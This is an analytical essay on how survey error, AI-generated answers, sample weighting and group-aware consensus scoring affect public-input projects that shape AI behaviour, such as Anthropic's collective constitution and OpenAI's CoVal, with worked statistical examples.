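An AI-generated response is worthless in a survey about shampoo, but in a survey about how AI should behave, it may also describe the model that wrote it. Suppose a participant in a project like CoVal asks ChatGPT what makes a good reply to a question about immigration, then pastes in the result. The text reflects values that OpenAI trained into ChatGPT, but the dataset records it as a criterion from a member of the public. OpenAI could then take it as evidence that the public shares those values.

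This error is hard to notice because the answer is relevant and well written. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns of data that appear human but contain "systematic, model-shaped distortions." Fluent AI text would probably pass CoVal's automated cleaning more easily than a person's clumsy sentence. Anthropic's design offered more protection than CoVal's because a pasted proposal still needed other participants' votes.

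AI-generated rankings could also make a developer's existing rules look more popular. Take the 80% agreement between participants and the Model Spec in OpenAI's 2025 study. OpenAI describes no checks for AI use, and there is no evidence that participants used it for their rankings. But suppose that 9% of the rankings came from a model that agreed with the Spec 95% of the time. By the mixture formula for bad answers, the agreement rate among the real people would be:

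(80% − 0.09 × 95%) / 0.91 = 78.5%

The true rate of disagreement would then be 21.5% instead of 20%. If AI generated 20% of the rankings, the true rate would be almost 24%. AI-generated rankings would therefore hide some cases in which the public wanted a change.

Repeating the process doesn't have to make the error grow. Let p be the share of the public that supports a rule, m the rate at which the current model endorses it, and e the share of answers that come from the model. The survey will measure (1 − e) × p + e × m. If engineers train the next model to match that result, then:

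new gap between model and public = e × old gap

If AI writes 10% of the answers, a 40-point gap shrinks to 4 points after one round and 0.4 after two. If AI writes 40% of them, the gap shrinks to 16 points and then 6.4. AI-generated answers therefore slow the correction but don't prevent it, as long as the developer follows the survey and the public's views stay the same.

Neither condition is certain to hold. OpenAI adopted only some of the edits it drew from its study. Rilla and colleagues point to evidence that AI-suggested wording can still affect people's tone and language after they stop using the tool. If models also change people's opinions, the public's views will move towards the model's, and even a survey with no AI-generated answers will record the result as sincere agreement.

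Unusual proposals are harder to recover than averages. If 9% of participants paste in a model's text instead of their own ideas, a proposal that only one person in the sample would have made has a 9% chance of never reaching the developer.

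## Can weighting repair the sample?

Weighting usually removes only a small part of a sample's error. In tests against official figures, weighting on demographic traits removed 6% to 10% of the average error in opt-in samples. Also weighting on traits closer to the survey's subject removed up to about 30%. Weighting doesn't correct careless answers, and it can make dishonest ones count for more.

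### Three ways to weight a sample

Post-stratification is the simplest method. Researchers divide the sample into categories whose size in the population they know, then give everyone in a category the same weight:

weight = category's share of the population / category's share of the sample

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to diagnose illnesses, and graduates are more likely than others to take part.

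| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Agree with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 50% |
| Non-graduates | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 70% |

Before weighting, support is 58% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%). After weighting, it is 62% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70%).

The method becomes impractical with many traits because it needs a category, or "cell", for every combination of them. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) explains that the number of cells is the product of the number of options for each trait. Six age groups, two sexes, four education levels, five ethnic groups and four regions make 960 cells, nearly one for each of Anthropic's 1,002 participants. Many cells would have no participants, so they would contain no answers to weight.

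Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. Suppose the same sample contains 350 male graduates, 250 male non-graduates, 250 female graduates and 150 female non-graduates, and the population is half men and half women. The software first weights men down and women up until each group makes up 50%. It then adjusts for education, which raises men to 50.9%. It repeats the two adjustments until both traits match the population. Raking needs only the population total for each trait, but it can leave combinations of traits, such as young graduates, out of proportion.

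Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) uses a statistical model to estimate opinion in cells with few participants or none. Researchers first fit a model that predicts people's answers from their traits. When a cell has little data, the model pulls its estimate towards those of similar cells. They then average the predictions, counting each cell according to its size in the population. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives the formula:

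estimate = sum over all cells of (N_j × p_j) / N

Here N_j is the number of people in cell j, p_j is the model's estimate of their support, and N is the size of the whole population. MRP needs population counts for every combination of traits and a separate model for each question. Anthropic's project would have needed 275 models, one for each statement.

### When weighting works

All three methods assume that participants in each category hold the same opinions, on average, as non-participants in that category. If that is wrong, weighting can increase the error. In the example above, 70% of the non-graduates in the sample supported the rule. Suppose the figure among all non-graduates is only 55%, because those who join panels are unusually cautious about AI. True support is then 53% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 55%). The unweighted result was five points too high, and the weighted result is nine points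 too high, because weighting gave more influence to the unrepresentative non-graduates.

*Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) lists two further conditions. The sample must include some people of every relevant kind, and the weighted sample must match the population on the traits that matter. OpenAI's study excluded people who cannot read English, and Anthropic's excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, so both fail the first condition, and weighting can't make up for the missing groups.

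Weighting worked in one unusual election survey, where all the conditions held reasonably well. In 2012, researchers polled about 345,000 users of the Xbox games console on the US presidential race. Men made up 93% of the sample and people over 65 only 1%, but after MRP the estimate was closer to the national result than a leading average of conventional polls. According to Mercer, this worked because the researchers knew each person's political party, which strongly predicts how people vote, and knew from an exit poll how common each type of voter was. The sample was also so large that even 1% of it was around 3,400 people. AI projects have far smaller samples, and no known trait predicts opinions about chatbots as well as party predicts votes.

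### Pew's test of methods and variables

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) is the most thorough test of weighting for opt-in samples. In 2016 the researchers collected more than 30,000 interviews from three American suppliers and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government and other surveys. They tested raking, two more complex methods and four combinations of the three, but not MRP, on samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people. One set of weights used age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. The other added political party, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians.

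The average error was 8.4 percentage points without weights, 7.7 after raking on demographics and 6.3 after raking on the longer list of variables. The best method lowered the error only to 6.0, so the choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference. All three suppliers had already filled demographic quotas, as several AI projects do, so demographic weighting had less to correct.

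Most of the improvement was on questions closely related to the added variables. The average error on political engagement, such as voting, fell from 22.3 points to 10.6. Weighting increased the error on personal finances. The participants were better educated than the public but also poorer, so giving graduates less weight corrected the education imbalance but made the sample even poorer.

The choice of variables could also change which side had a majority. Support for Obamacare was 51% with demographic weights and 46% with the longer list. Mercer and colleagues could not say for certain which was right, though the results with the longer list were closer to polls that used random samples. On a less partisan question, 72% agreed under both sets of weights that the economy unfairly favours powerful interests.

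These results also allow a rough estimate of the error in the AI projects. The usual error of 3 to 6 points is what remains after political and religious weighting, which the AI projects lack. If such weighting removes about a quarter of the error, as raking did here, the average error without it would be 4 to 8 points.

### Newer tests

Kocar and Baffour (2023) found much the same in *Comparing and Improving the Accuracy of Nonprobability Samples*, which tested six methods on five Australian opt-in panels against 18 benchmarks. Using basic demographics, raking reduced the average error by 6% and MRP reduced it by 8% to 10%. On six questions about health and wellbeing, basic weighting made the least accurate panel worse.

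| Test | Traits used | Method | Average error before (points) | Average error after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three US suppliers, 2016 | Demographics | Raking | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |
| Three US suppliers, 2016 | Demographics, politics and religion | Best of seven | 8.4 | 6.0 | 29% |
| Five Australian panels combined | Demographics | Raking | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6% |
| Five Australian panels combined | Demographics | MRP | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |
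| Five Australian panels combined | Demographics, household type, smoking and drinking | Best of five | 7.1 | 5.5 | 23% |

The Australian panels came close to the accuracy of a probability panel when the weights included smoking and drinking. These traits suited the test because many of the remaining questions were about health. Weighting by traits related to internet habits helped only some of these online panels.

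A recent study of Twitter users is more encouraging. For *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) gave the same survey to 949 Twitter users and a probability sample of 2,001 people. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. The researchers used demographics, political ideology, and technological and psychological traits to estimate how likely each kind of person was to be in the Twitter sample, then gave more weight to the unlikely ones. After weighting, the two samples matched on 25 of 27 political attitudes.

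This is better evidence about values than a test on smoking or food stamps. But weighting widens the margin of error, so some differences may have become too uncertain to detect even though they are not small. The method also needed a probability sample to show how common each psychological trait was. A developer who has to pay for such a sample could ask its members about chatbots directly, although one probability survey could supply the figures for weighting many later opt-in surveys.

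### What weighting costs

Unequal weights increase random error, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose that 200 people in a sample of 1,000 have a weight of 3 and the other 800 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 1,000 (200 × 3 + 800 × 0.5), and their squares add up to 2,000 (200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25):

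effective sample size = 1,000² / 2,000 = 500

The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to 4.4. This formula covers only the random error that the weights add, not any remaining selection bias. It can also overstate the added error if the weights are closely related to the answers. In the Pew study, adjusting a sample of 2,000 raised the average margin of error from 1.3 points to 1.9, about the same effect as losing half the participants.

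Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people judged each item. Suppose that weighting cuts the bias from five points to three, a better result than any in the table above, and halves the effective sample size. For an evenly divided question, the combined root-mean-square error would be:

| People judging each item | Example | Error without weights (points) | Error with weights (points) |
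|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A question put to a whole sample | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 139 | A statement in Anthropic's project | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 17 | A prompt in CoVal | 13.1 | 17.4 |

Weighting is clearly worthwhile when everyone answers the same question. It makes almost no difference to the result for a single statement in Anthropic's project, and it would make the result for a single CoVal prompt less accurate. But averaging over many items tends to cancel random errors and not a bias in one direction, so weights could still help OpenAI measure a general pattern, such as how often participants disagree with its Model Spec.

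The drawbacks of weighting are greatest when the sample is very unlike the population. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a Twitter survey in which 46% of women married to men had kept their surname. Weighting to match the US population reduced the figure to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking, which gave some women a weight above 30.

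With weights that large, one person can noticeably change a poll. *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016) describes a 19-year-old Trump supporter in a panel of about 3,000 people run by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times. In some rounds, the teenager counted 30 times as much as the average participant, or 1% of the sample, and could improve Trump's margin by a point. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) disputes that weighting was the main reason the poll had Trump ahead when others did not.

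Researchers usually limit such weights. Kocar and Baffour capped theirs at 5, and Mercer trimmed the most extreme 1% at each end in his 2024 survey. Limiting the weights lowers random error but brings back some of the imbalance they were meant to remove.

### When a bogus respondent gets a large weight

The poll's results would have shifted just as much if the 19-year-old had lied about his age or race. Weighting relies on what participants say about themselves, and bogus respondents often claim to be members of hard-to-recruit groups.

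Suppose a group makes up 10% of the public, and a sample of 1,000 people contains 30 real members of it. The sample also contains 50 bogus respondents, 20 of whom claim to belong to the group. The group appears to make up 5% of the sample, so everyone who claims membership gets a weight of 2, and everyone else about 0.95.

bogus share after weighting = (20 × 2 + 30 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 6.8%

Weighting has raised the contamination rate from 5% to 6.8%. Although the weighted sample appears to represent the group perfectly, real members count for only 6% of the result (30 × 2 / 1,000) instead of the 10% they should, and impostors make up the other 4%.

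False claims of group membership don't always raise the contamination rate. If so many people claim membership that the group appears too large, weighting reduces the influence of everyone who claims it. If the people claiming membership have filled a quota, the group appears to be the right size, so weighting doesn't change their influence. In both cases, the real members still count for too little.

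Researchers should therefore remove bogus respondents before calculating weights, but the result may still be inaccurate. In Mercer's 2024 survey, removing them revealed that the sincere participants leaned towards Harris. He screened the sample in three ways and reweighted it on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region each time, but Harris still led by three to seven points.

### Whose opinions should the weights represent?

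Before calculating any weights, a developer has to decide which population the sample should match. This is a decision about whose opinions should count, which statistics can't settle.

Counting only users favours the people who know the product and live with its faults, while counting all adults also includes people who avoid chatbots, perhaps because they object to how chatbots behave. A broader target would be everyone AI affects, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI model screens or a patient whose doctor consults one. That is arguably the fairest choice, but no list of these people exists, and nobody knows their average age or education. A developer would have to use all adults as an approximation, which leaves out children.

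A global project must also choose how to weight countries. Weighting by population treats people equally, while giving each country the same weight protects small countries from being outvoted. With equal weights, one Icelander would count more than 3,000 times as much as one Indian.

These choices can reverse a majority. In this invented example, two countries vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to give legal advice.

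| Group | Adults (millions) | Support the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, users | 60 | 35% |
| Country A, non-users | 40 | 50% |
| Country B, users | 100 | 45% |
| Country B, non-users | 300 | 61% |

Support is 41% among all adults in country A and 57% in country B. The overall result depends on the target:

| Target population | Support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Users, weighted by population | 41% | Rule fails |
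| All adults, with each country weighted equally | 49% | Rule narrowly fails |
| All adults, weighted by population | 54% | Rule passes |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row, and no row contains sampling error. A developer should announce its target before collecting data. Otherwise, it could look at all three results and choose the target that gives the one it prefers.

This choice also affects results in real data. In Meta's five-country survey, support for the default reply ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. India has about two-thirds of the five countries' combined population, so weighting by population would put overall support between about 39% and 44%, depending on the other three countries' figures. If the countries were weighted equally, it could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

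Datasets of ratings also require a choice between weighting people equally and weighting answers equally, because some people contribute many more answers than others. Suppose that 20 enthusiasts give 100 answers each and 80 other people give 10 each. The enthusiasts make up 20% of the participants but provide 71% of the answers. If they favour blunt replies 40% of the time and everyone else does so 60% of the time, blunt replies have a 56% majority when people are weighted equally, but their share falls to 46% when answers are.

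If the aim is to represent the public, weighting each person equally is easier to defend than weighting each answer equally. To weight people equally, researchers divide each answer's weight by the number of answers that person gave. A developer that pools its ratings without weights counts every answer equally, perhaps without meaning to. This makes fuller use of the data, but it gives the most influence to people with the most time or the greatest need for the money.

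### Which traits would AI projects need?

A trait is useful for weighting only if it is linked to both taking part and the opinion being measured. A developer also needs to know how common the trait is in the target population. For opinions on AI behaviour in the United States, the traits likely to be considered meet these requirements to varying degrees.

| Trait | Reason to use it | Source of population figures |
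|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, ethnicity, region | Graduates and men in PRISM asked for somewhat different values | Large government surveys |
| Party, ideology, religion | Linked to many social attitudes | Good probability surveys, but no government survey |
| Use of AI | May affect support for restrictions on chatbots | Probability polls, which go out of date quickly |
| Trust in technology companies, attitude to risk | Probably close to opinions about AI rules | A probability survey that asks the same questions |
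| Number of surveys taken | Helps to distinguish panel members from the public | A probability survey that asks the same question |

Weighting on politics also depends on participants being willing to state their political position, and about half of the Italians in Community Alignment gave none. Mercer and colleagues also warn that if the public's party loyalties shift, weighting to an outdated figure will hide the shift.

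AI use changes much faster than party loyalty, but weighting to even a rough estimate of it could help. Suppose that 90% of a sample uses chatbots, compared with 60% of the public, and that users are 20 points less likely to support a restriction. The unweighted survey will understate support by 6 points (0.30 × 20). If the developer weights to an old poll that put use at 50%, the survey will overstate support by 2 points (0.10 × 20). Weighting to the old figure still removes two-thirds of the error, provided that the users and non-users in the sample resemble those in the public. This condition is hard to meet for non-users, because those in an opt-in panel avoid chatbots but take surveys online.

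These figures are harder to find for a project covering dozens of countries. The developer would need a recent probability survey in each country that asked about AI use, politics and trust in the same words as its own questionnaire. Without such surveys, it can weight on age, sex and perhaps education, but weighting on traits like these removed less than a tenth of the error in most of the tests.

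## How do these errors change which principles are adopted?

Survey errors matter most for the many principles near the cutoff for adoption, and rarely change the outcome for a principle that nearly everyone likes or nearly everyone rejects. How much they matter depends on how the developer sets the cutoff. Anthropic's scoring rule gave each opinion group equal power, so a small group could block a principle. CoVal's short lists of criteria have the opposite weakness, because a small group has little influence on them. At OpenAI, a reasoning model and the company's staff filtered the public's preferences before anything reached the Model Spec, which reduced the influence of both survey errors and the public.

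### From proposals to statements

Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275. Huang and colleagues say in their blog post on the project that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set beforehand. Where possible, the moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

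Losing 76% of submissions is unusual for Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic used. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. In the 112 whose records allowed a comparison, organisers rejected 45% of participants' statements. The higher figure in Anthropic's project could reflect worse submissions, stricter moderators or both. Moderation is a good defence against nonsense, but it also denies a fair vote to sincere proposals that moderators misjudge.

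The team also supplied 21 "seed statements" as examples, and the published lists suggest that these had some influence. Nine of the 75 principles in the final public constitution contain the wording of a seed statement, either alone or merged with participants' versions. Five of those nine seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution, including one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Huang and colleagues, however, thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them.

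Participants voted for these statements, and some had proposed similar ones, so the ideas might have been adopted anyway. But Huang and colleagues report that the public constitution shares roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's own. Part of that overlap comes from examples the team wrote, so the public did not reach all of the shared concepts independently.

### How many votes were there?

The published vote counts are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 38,252 votes from 1,002 participants, which is about 38 votes per person, but they describe this as "an average of 34 votes per person". Anthropic (2023) also gives an average of 34 in its comparison of the two constitutions.

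There are two plausible explanations. Someone may have divided by the 1,127 statements instead of the number of people, which gives 33.9. Or the vote total may include votes from participants the team later removed as invalid, in which case about 1,125 people voted and the team removed about 11% of them.

The second explanation would also mean that fewer votes counted towards the final result. If 1,002 people cast 34 votes each, the average statement received about 124 votes, not 139. The difference hardly affects the estimates below, but it would be useful to know whether the removal rate was 11%, since Huang and colleagues give no contamination rate.

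### Scoring by group-aware consensus

To choose among the 275 statements, the team calculated a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups, putting people who vote alike together. In this project there were two groups. The score multiplies their levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 85% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85). If support is 100% in group A and 70% in group B, the average is still 85%, but the score falls to 0.70. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" vote, because the formula uses only the share who agree.

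Multiplying is meant to stop a majority from imposing principles that a minority rejects. The Collective Intelligence Project uses the same method in *Community Models*, a later framework that lets any group write a constitution for an AI model.

The team set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing one. It matched the number to make the two comparable and training more likely to work. Two people independently split the public's statements into separate ideas and then settled their differences. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. It then merged similar statements, leaving 75 principles.

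Many statements scored close to this cutoff. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, but the median was 0.70, just below the cutoff. The scores were clustered because participants agreed with most of the statements they read. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues see this agreement as evidence of common ground on how AI should behave. It may be, but high agreement is normal on Polis whatever the topic. In the conversations Gelauff studied, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

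### Chance near the cutoff

A simple illustration shows how much luck could affect the ranking. Suppose a statement received 139 votes, divided equally between the two groups, and that 85% of each group would agree with it if everyone voted. The standard error of each group's result, which measures its typical random error, is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 69.5) = 0.043

The standard error of the score combines the errors from both groups:

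√2 × 0.85 × 0.043 = 0.051

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.10. The statement's true score is 0.72, but its measured score could easily fall anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82.

The next table gives the chance that a statement would score above 0.723, under the same assumptions. A statement's "true score" is the score it would get if the survey had an unlimited number of similar participants.

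| True score | Chance of scoring above 0.723 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 9% |
| 0.70 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 71% |
| 0.80 | 95% |

A statement at the median had about a one-in-three chance of adoption. Luck could also rank two statements in the wrong order. If their true scores were 0.70 and 0.75, the one with the lower score would rank higher about a quarter of the time.

These figures are based on the average number of votes per statement, but Polis doesn't distribute votes equally. Gelauff used the source code to work out how Polis chose which statement to show next between 2018 and March 2025, a period that includes Anthropic's project. It was more likely to show statements that were new, divided the groups, or had won agreement. After 30 votes, a statement that everyone had supported was 961 times as likely to appear next as an otherwise similar statement that everyone had opposed.

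Early votes therefore strongly influence how many people see a statement. By the same formula, a statement whose first two voters agreed gets 81 times the priority of one whose first two voters passed. If those two people passed because they weren't paying attention, a good proposal could go largely unseen. Popular statements collect extra votes, so their scores are more precise than in the illustration, but even with 200 votes the margin of error would be 0.08.

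Selection bias adds to the uncertainty. If people who join opt-in panels are 3 to 6 percentage points less likely than the public to agree with a statement, in both groups, its score falls from 0.72 to between 0.67 and 0.62. The team adopted the top-ranked statements, so a bias that affected every statement equally would do little harm. A bias that favours some statements over others is more harmful, for instance if panel members are keener than the public on rules about creativity and less keen on rules about caution.

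### What bad answers do to the score

Now suppose that 7% of the votes are bad, a rate within the range researchers have found on opt-in panels. If the bad votes are random choices between "agree", "disagree" and "pass", a third of them will be "agree". The measured agreement in each group is then:

0.93 × 85% + 0.07 × 33% = 81.4%

The score falls from 0.72 to 0.66. If the bad votes all come from people who agree with everything, measured agreement rises to 86.1% and the score to 0.74.

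With a fixed cutoff of 0.723, random clicking would do more damage than constant agreement, wrongly excluding statements with true scores between about 0.72 and 0.79. Constant agreement would wrongly admit only those between about 0.70 and 0.72, because it raises the score little when most people already support a statement.

But Anthropic's team fixed the number of ideas, not the cutoff, so the list depended on how the statements ranked, which uniform noise affects much less. If every statement gets the same share of bad votes, and the same share of those bad votes is "agree", the statement with more true agreement in a group will also have more measured agreement. Multiplying the two groups' results can then reverse the order of two statements only if their scores were already almost equal. With 7% random votes, nearly all the scores near the cutoff would fall, and the cutoff would fall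 with them, so the team would have adopted almost the same list, apart from differences due to chance.

This protection depends on the bad votes being spread evenly across the groups. They may not be, because Polis groups people by how they vote, so participants who agree with everything are likely to end up together. The following example compares two statements when 7% of all votes come from such people, first with those people spread evenly across the groups and then with all of them in group B, where they cast 14% of the votes.

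| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True agreement in group A | 85% | 98% |
| True agreement in group B | 85% | 73% |
| True score | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| Score with bad votes spread evenly | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| Score with all bad votes in group B | 0.740 | 0.752 |

Statement 1 has the higher true score and keeps its lead when the bad votes are spread evenly. When all the bad votes are in group B, statement 2 overtakes it, because the people who agree with everything hide some of that group's real opposition. Anthropic chose group-aware consensus to protect minorities from principles they dislike, and this kind of error weakens that protection.

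### How a small group can block a principle

Group-aware consensus gives every group equal weight, whether it has 60 people or 600, so a small group of bogus respondents could have something close to a veto.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 participants are fraudulent accounts run by one person. They vote alike, and Polis puts them in a third group, separate from the two groups of sincere participants. A principle with 95% support in each sincere group would normally score 0.90. If only one in eight of the fraudulent accounts agrees with it, the score drops to 0.11 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.125), and the principle would not be adopted. In a simple vote count, the same accounts would reduce its support only from 95% to 90%.

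The same accounts could not force a principle in, because if they all agreed with a statement, they would only multiply its score by one. Group-aware consensus therefore makes it hard for a small organised group to add a principle but easy for it to remove one.

Random clickers are less likely to have a veto because they don't vote alike, so the software is unlikely to group them together. Copies of the same AI agent might well vote alike. But Anthropic's participants formed only two groups, so bad respondents could have had a veto only if they dominated one of them.

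Sincere people can have the same power. In Collective Dialogues, a separate project, members of the US public helped write guidelines for AI assistants on topics such as vaccine information. According to OpenAI, every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. They lost under majority voting, but they could have blocked every restriction if they had formed their own opinion group under group-aware consensus.

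Small groups also make the scores less precise, even when everyone answers honestly. If 60 sincere people formed a third group in a survey the size of Anthropic's, only about eight of them would vote on a typical statement. With 85% support in all three groups, the score would be 0.61 with a margin of error of 0.20, twice the margin with two equal groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis identified five opinion groups among 104 online voters, an average of about 21 people per group. If everyone in a group that size voted on a statement, one person could change the group's agreement by about five percentage points.

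### How stable are the groups?

Because the groups influence the score so much, it matters whether sorting the participants again would produce the same groups. Gelauff's results suggest that it often would not.

Polis recalculates its groups repeatedly while people are voting, and each calculation starts from the previous result, so the final groups can depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff also tried to reconstruct who belonged to each group, but could not do so meaningfully from the exported data.

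This means that a statement's score partly reflects arbitrary features of the software. With 85% support in every group, a statement scores 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.61 if there are three. The extra group would lower every statement's score, but it would most reduce the scores of statements its members disliked, so it could change which ones were adopted. This doesn't show that the reported groups were wrong, since there is no correct answer to compare them with, and Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better.

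Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they broadly agree. This is fairly harmless, because when both groups support a statement equally, its score is the square of its overall support, and the ranking is the same as a ranking by popularity.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, raises doubts about Polis's method. Most participants vote on only some of the statements, and Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a technique for summarising many variables in a few. Grossi notes that this technique is not designed for binary data such as "agree" and "disagree" votes.

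If the average participant voted on 38 of the 275 statements, 86% of the possible votes were missing from Anthropic's data. Huang and colleagues released their data and calculations. Other researchers could therefore check whether leaving out some participants or filling in the missing votes differently changes Anthropic's groups, and whether people who agreed with everything ended up in the same group.

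Demographic groups avoid some of these problems because researchers define them before anyone votes. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports support for its guidelines by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported each set of guidelines overall, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group. Bogus respondents can't create a new group, though they can still lie about which one they belong to.

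The project also put the final text to a new sample of the public. This matters because choosing the highest-scoring statements tends to favour those whose scores were raised by chance in the first vote, and their support will usually look lower in a second sample. Huang and colleagues describe no second vote, so nobody knows how many of the 75 principles would have passed again, or whether participants would have accepted the merged and reworded versions.

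### Agreement without importance

Even without errors, a high score shows only that few people objected. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026), a theoretical paper on finding common ground, argues that a good consensus should have high approval on the issues most important to the discussion, and that choosing statements by widespread approval alone can favour less relevant ones.

Several of Anthropic's public principles tell the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Almost anyone would agree with these, including someone who had barely read them, so nobody can tell from the votes whether people supported them or weren't paying attention. The principles also give an AI model little guidance.

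Contested statements, on which guidance would be more useful, tended not to be adopted. One of the team's seed statements put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached the constitution, because the two opinion groups did not agree on them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give more weight to principles people considered more important, and that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

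They also mention an alternative that would have made errors near the cutoff less serious. They could have kept every statement and used its score to decide how often it influenced training. A sampling error of 0.10 would then make a typical principle about 14% more or less influential. Under the rule they used, which adopted some statements and discarded the rest, the same error could determine whether the principle was included in the constitution.

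### How CoVal chooses its criteria

For each prompt in CoVal, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. CoVal does not sort people into opinion groups. Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the results. CoVal-full contains an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including some that contradict each other. CoVal-core has four criteria for about 95% of prompts and two or three for the rest.

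To make the short lists, a language model rewrote negative criteria as positive ones, merged criteria that repeated the same idea and adjusted their scores. The aim was then to select up to four non-conflicting criteria with the highest average ratings, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool."

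A minority opinion group can veto a principle under Anthropic's method, but in CoVal it can do little more than lower a criterion's average rating. Suppose 17 people rate a criterion, and 12 give it +8 while five give it −6. The average is +3.9, which could be enough to put the criterion on the short list. If the 12 and the five were separate opinion groups under Anthropic's group-aware consensus, the criterion would score zero, because nobody in the second group supports it.

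One of the published short lists concerns a parent who wants help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay. One criterion is that the reply should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people in the study's 19 countries would presumably disagree, but the short list doesn't show that.

Requiring that criteria not conflict can also remove the most contested questions. In another prompt, a manager wants to avoid hiring women. Participants favoured both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone in CoVal-full. Neither appears in CoVal-core, whose four criteria include warning about the legal risks and challenging sexist stereotypes. The shorter list is easier for a model to follow, but it no longer shows that participants were divided on whether to express moral disapproval.

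Bad answers affect ready-made and participant-written criteria differently. About 17 people rated each prompt's ready-made criteria, so one person who gives +10 instead of −5 raises a criterion's average rating by about 0.9 points. Only the author rated each participant-written criterion, so if that person was careless or pasted in a language model's suggestion, no one else's rating offsets the error.

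The fourth-root formula in CoVal-full gives some protection against one person's extreme rating. A criterion rated +10 by its author alone contributes 10 points to the score, while one rated +7 on average by 17 people contributes about 14. If only average ratings counted, the author's criterion would score higher. CoVal-core uses average ratings, adjusted when similar criteria are merged, but Hitzig and colleagues don't give the adjustment formula. If the adjustment ignores the number of raters, one enthusiastic or dishonest person could get a criterion onto the short list more easily than 17 people with moderate views could.

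The cleaning and review should have caught the most obvious cases, but they would be less effective against fluent AI-generated criteria, which are clear, relevant and easy to apply.

### Do CoVal's criteria predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested CoVal on new replies to 140 of its prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked three replies. The first was the favourite from the original study. For the second, a language model rewrote the favourite to satisfy more of the criteria. For the third, the model rewrote the favourite to be generally clearer and more helpful, without seeing the criteria.

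Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Careless answers explain little of the disagreement with the scores, because if 7% of the choices were random, the figure for the rest would be only about one point higher.

CoVal predicted the group's views better than those of individuals. When the researchers averaged participants' rankings for each prompt, CoVal-full put 75% of the pairs of replies in the same order as the group, and CoVal-core 76%. Group views can be easier to predict because people disagree. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a score that favours A will match the group's order but be wrong about 40% of individuals.

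The 75% figure may be too high, because the test included a reply that a model had written to satisfy the criteria. In the original study, which included no such replies, CoVal-full agreed with the crowd on only 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%, even though the same participants had supplied both the criteria and the rankings.

Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly because the original replies had a wider range of scores. But they also found that people's preferences are easier to predict when scores differ more, so the original study should have been the easier test. Its lower result suggests that the criteria work better for identifying replies written to satisfy them than for explaining which ordinary replies people like.

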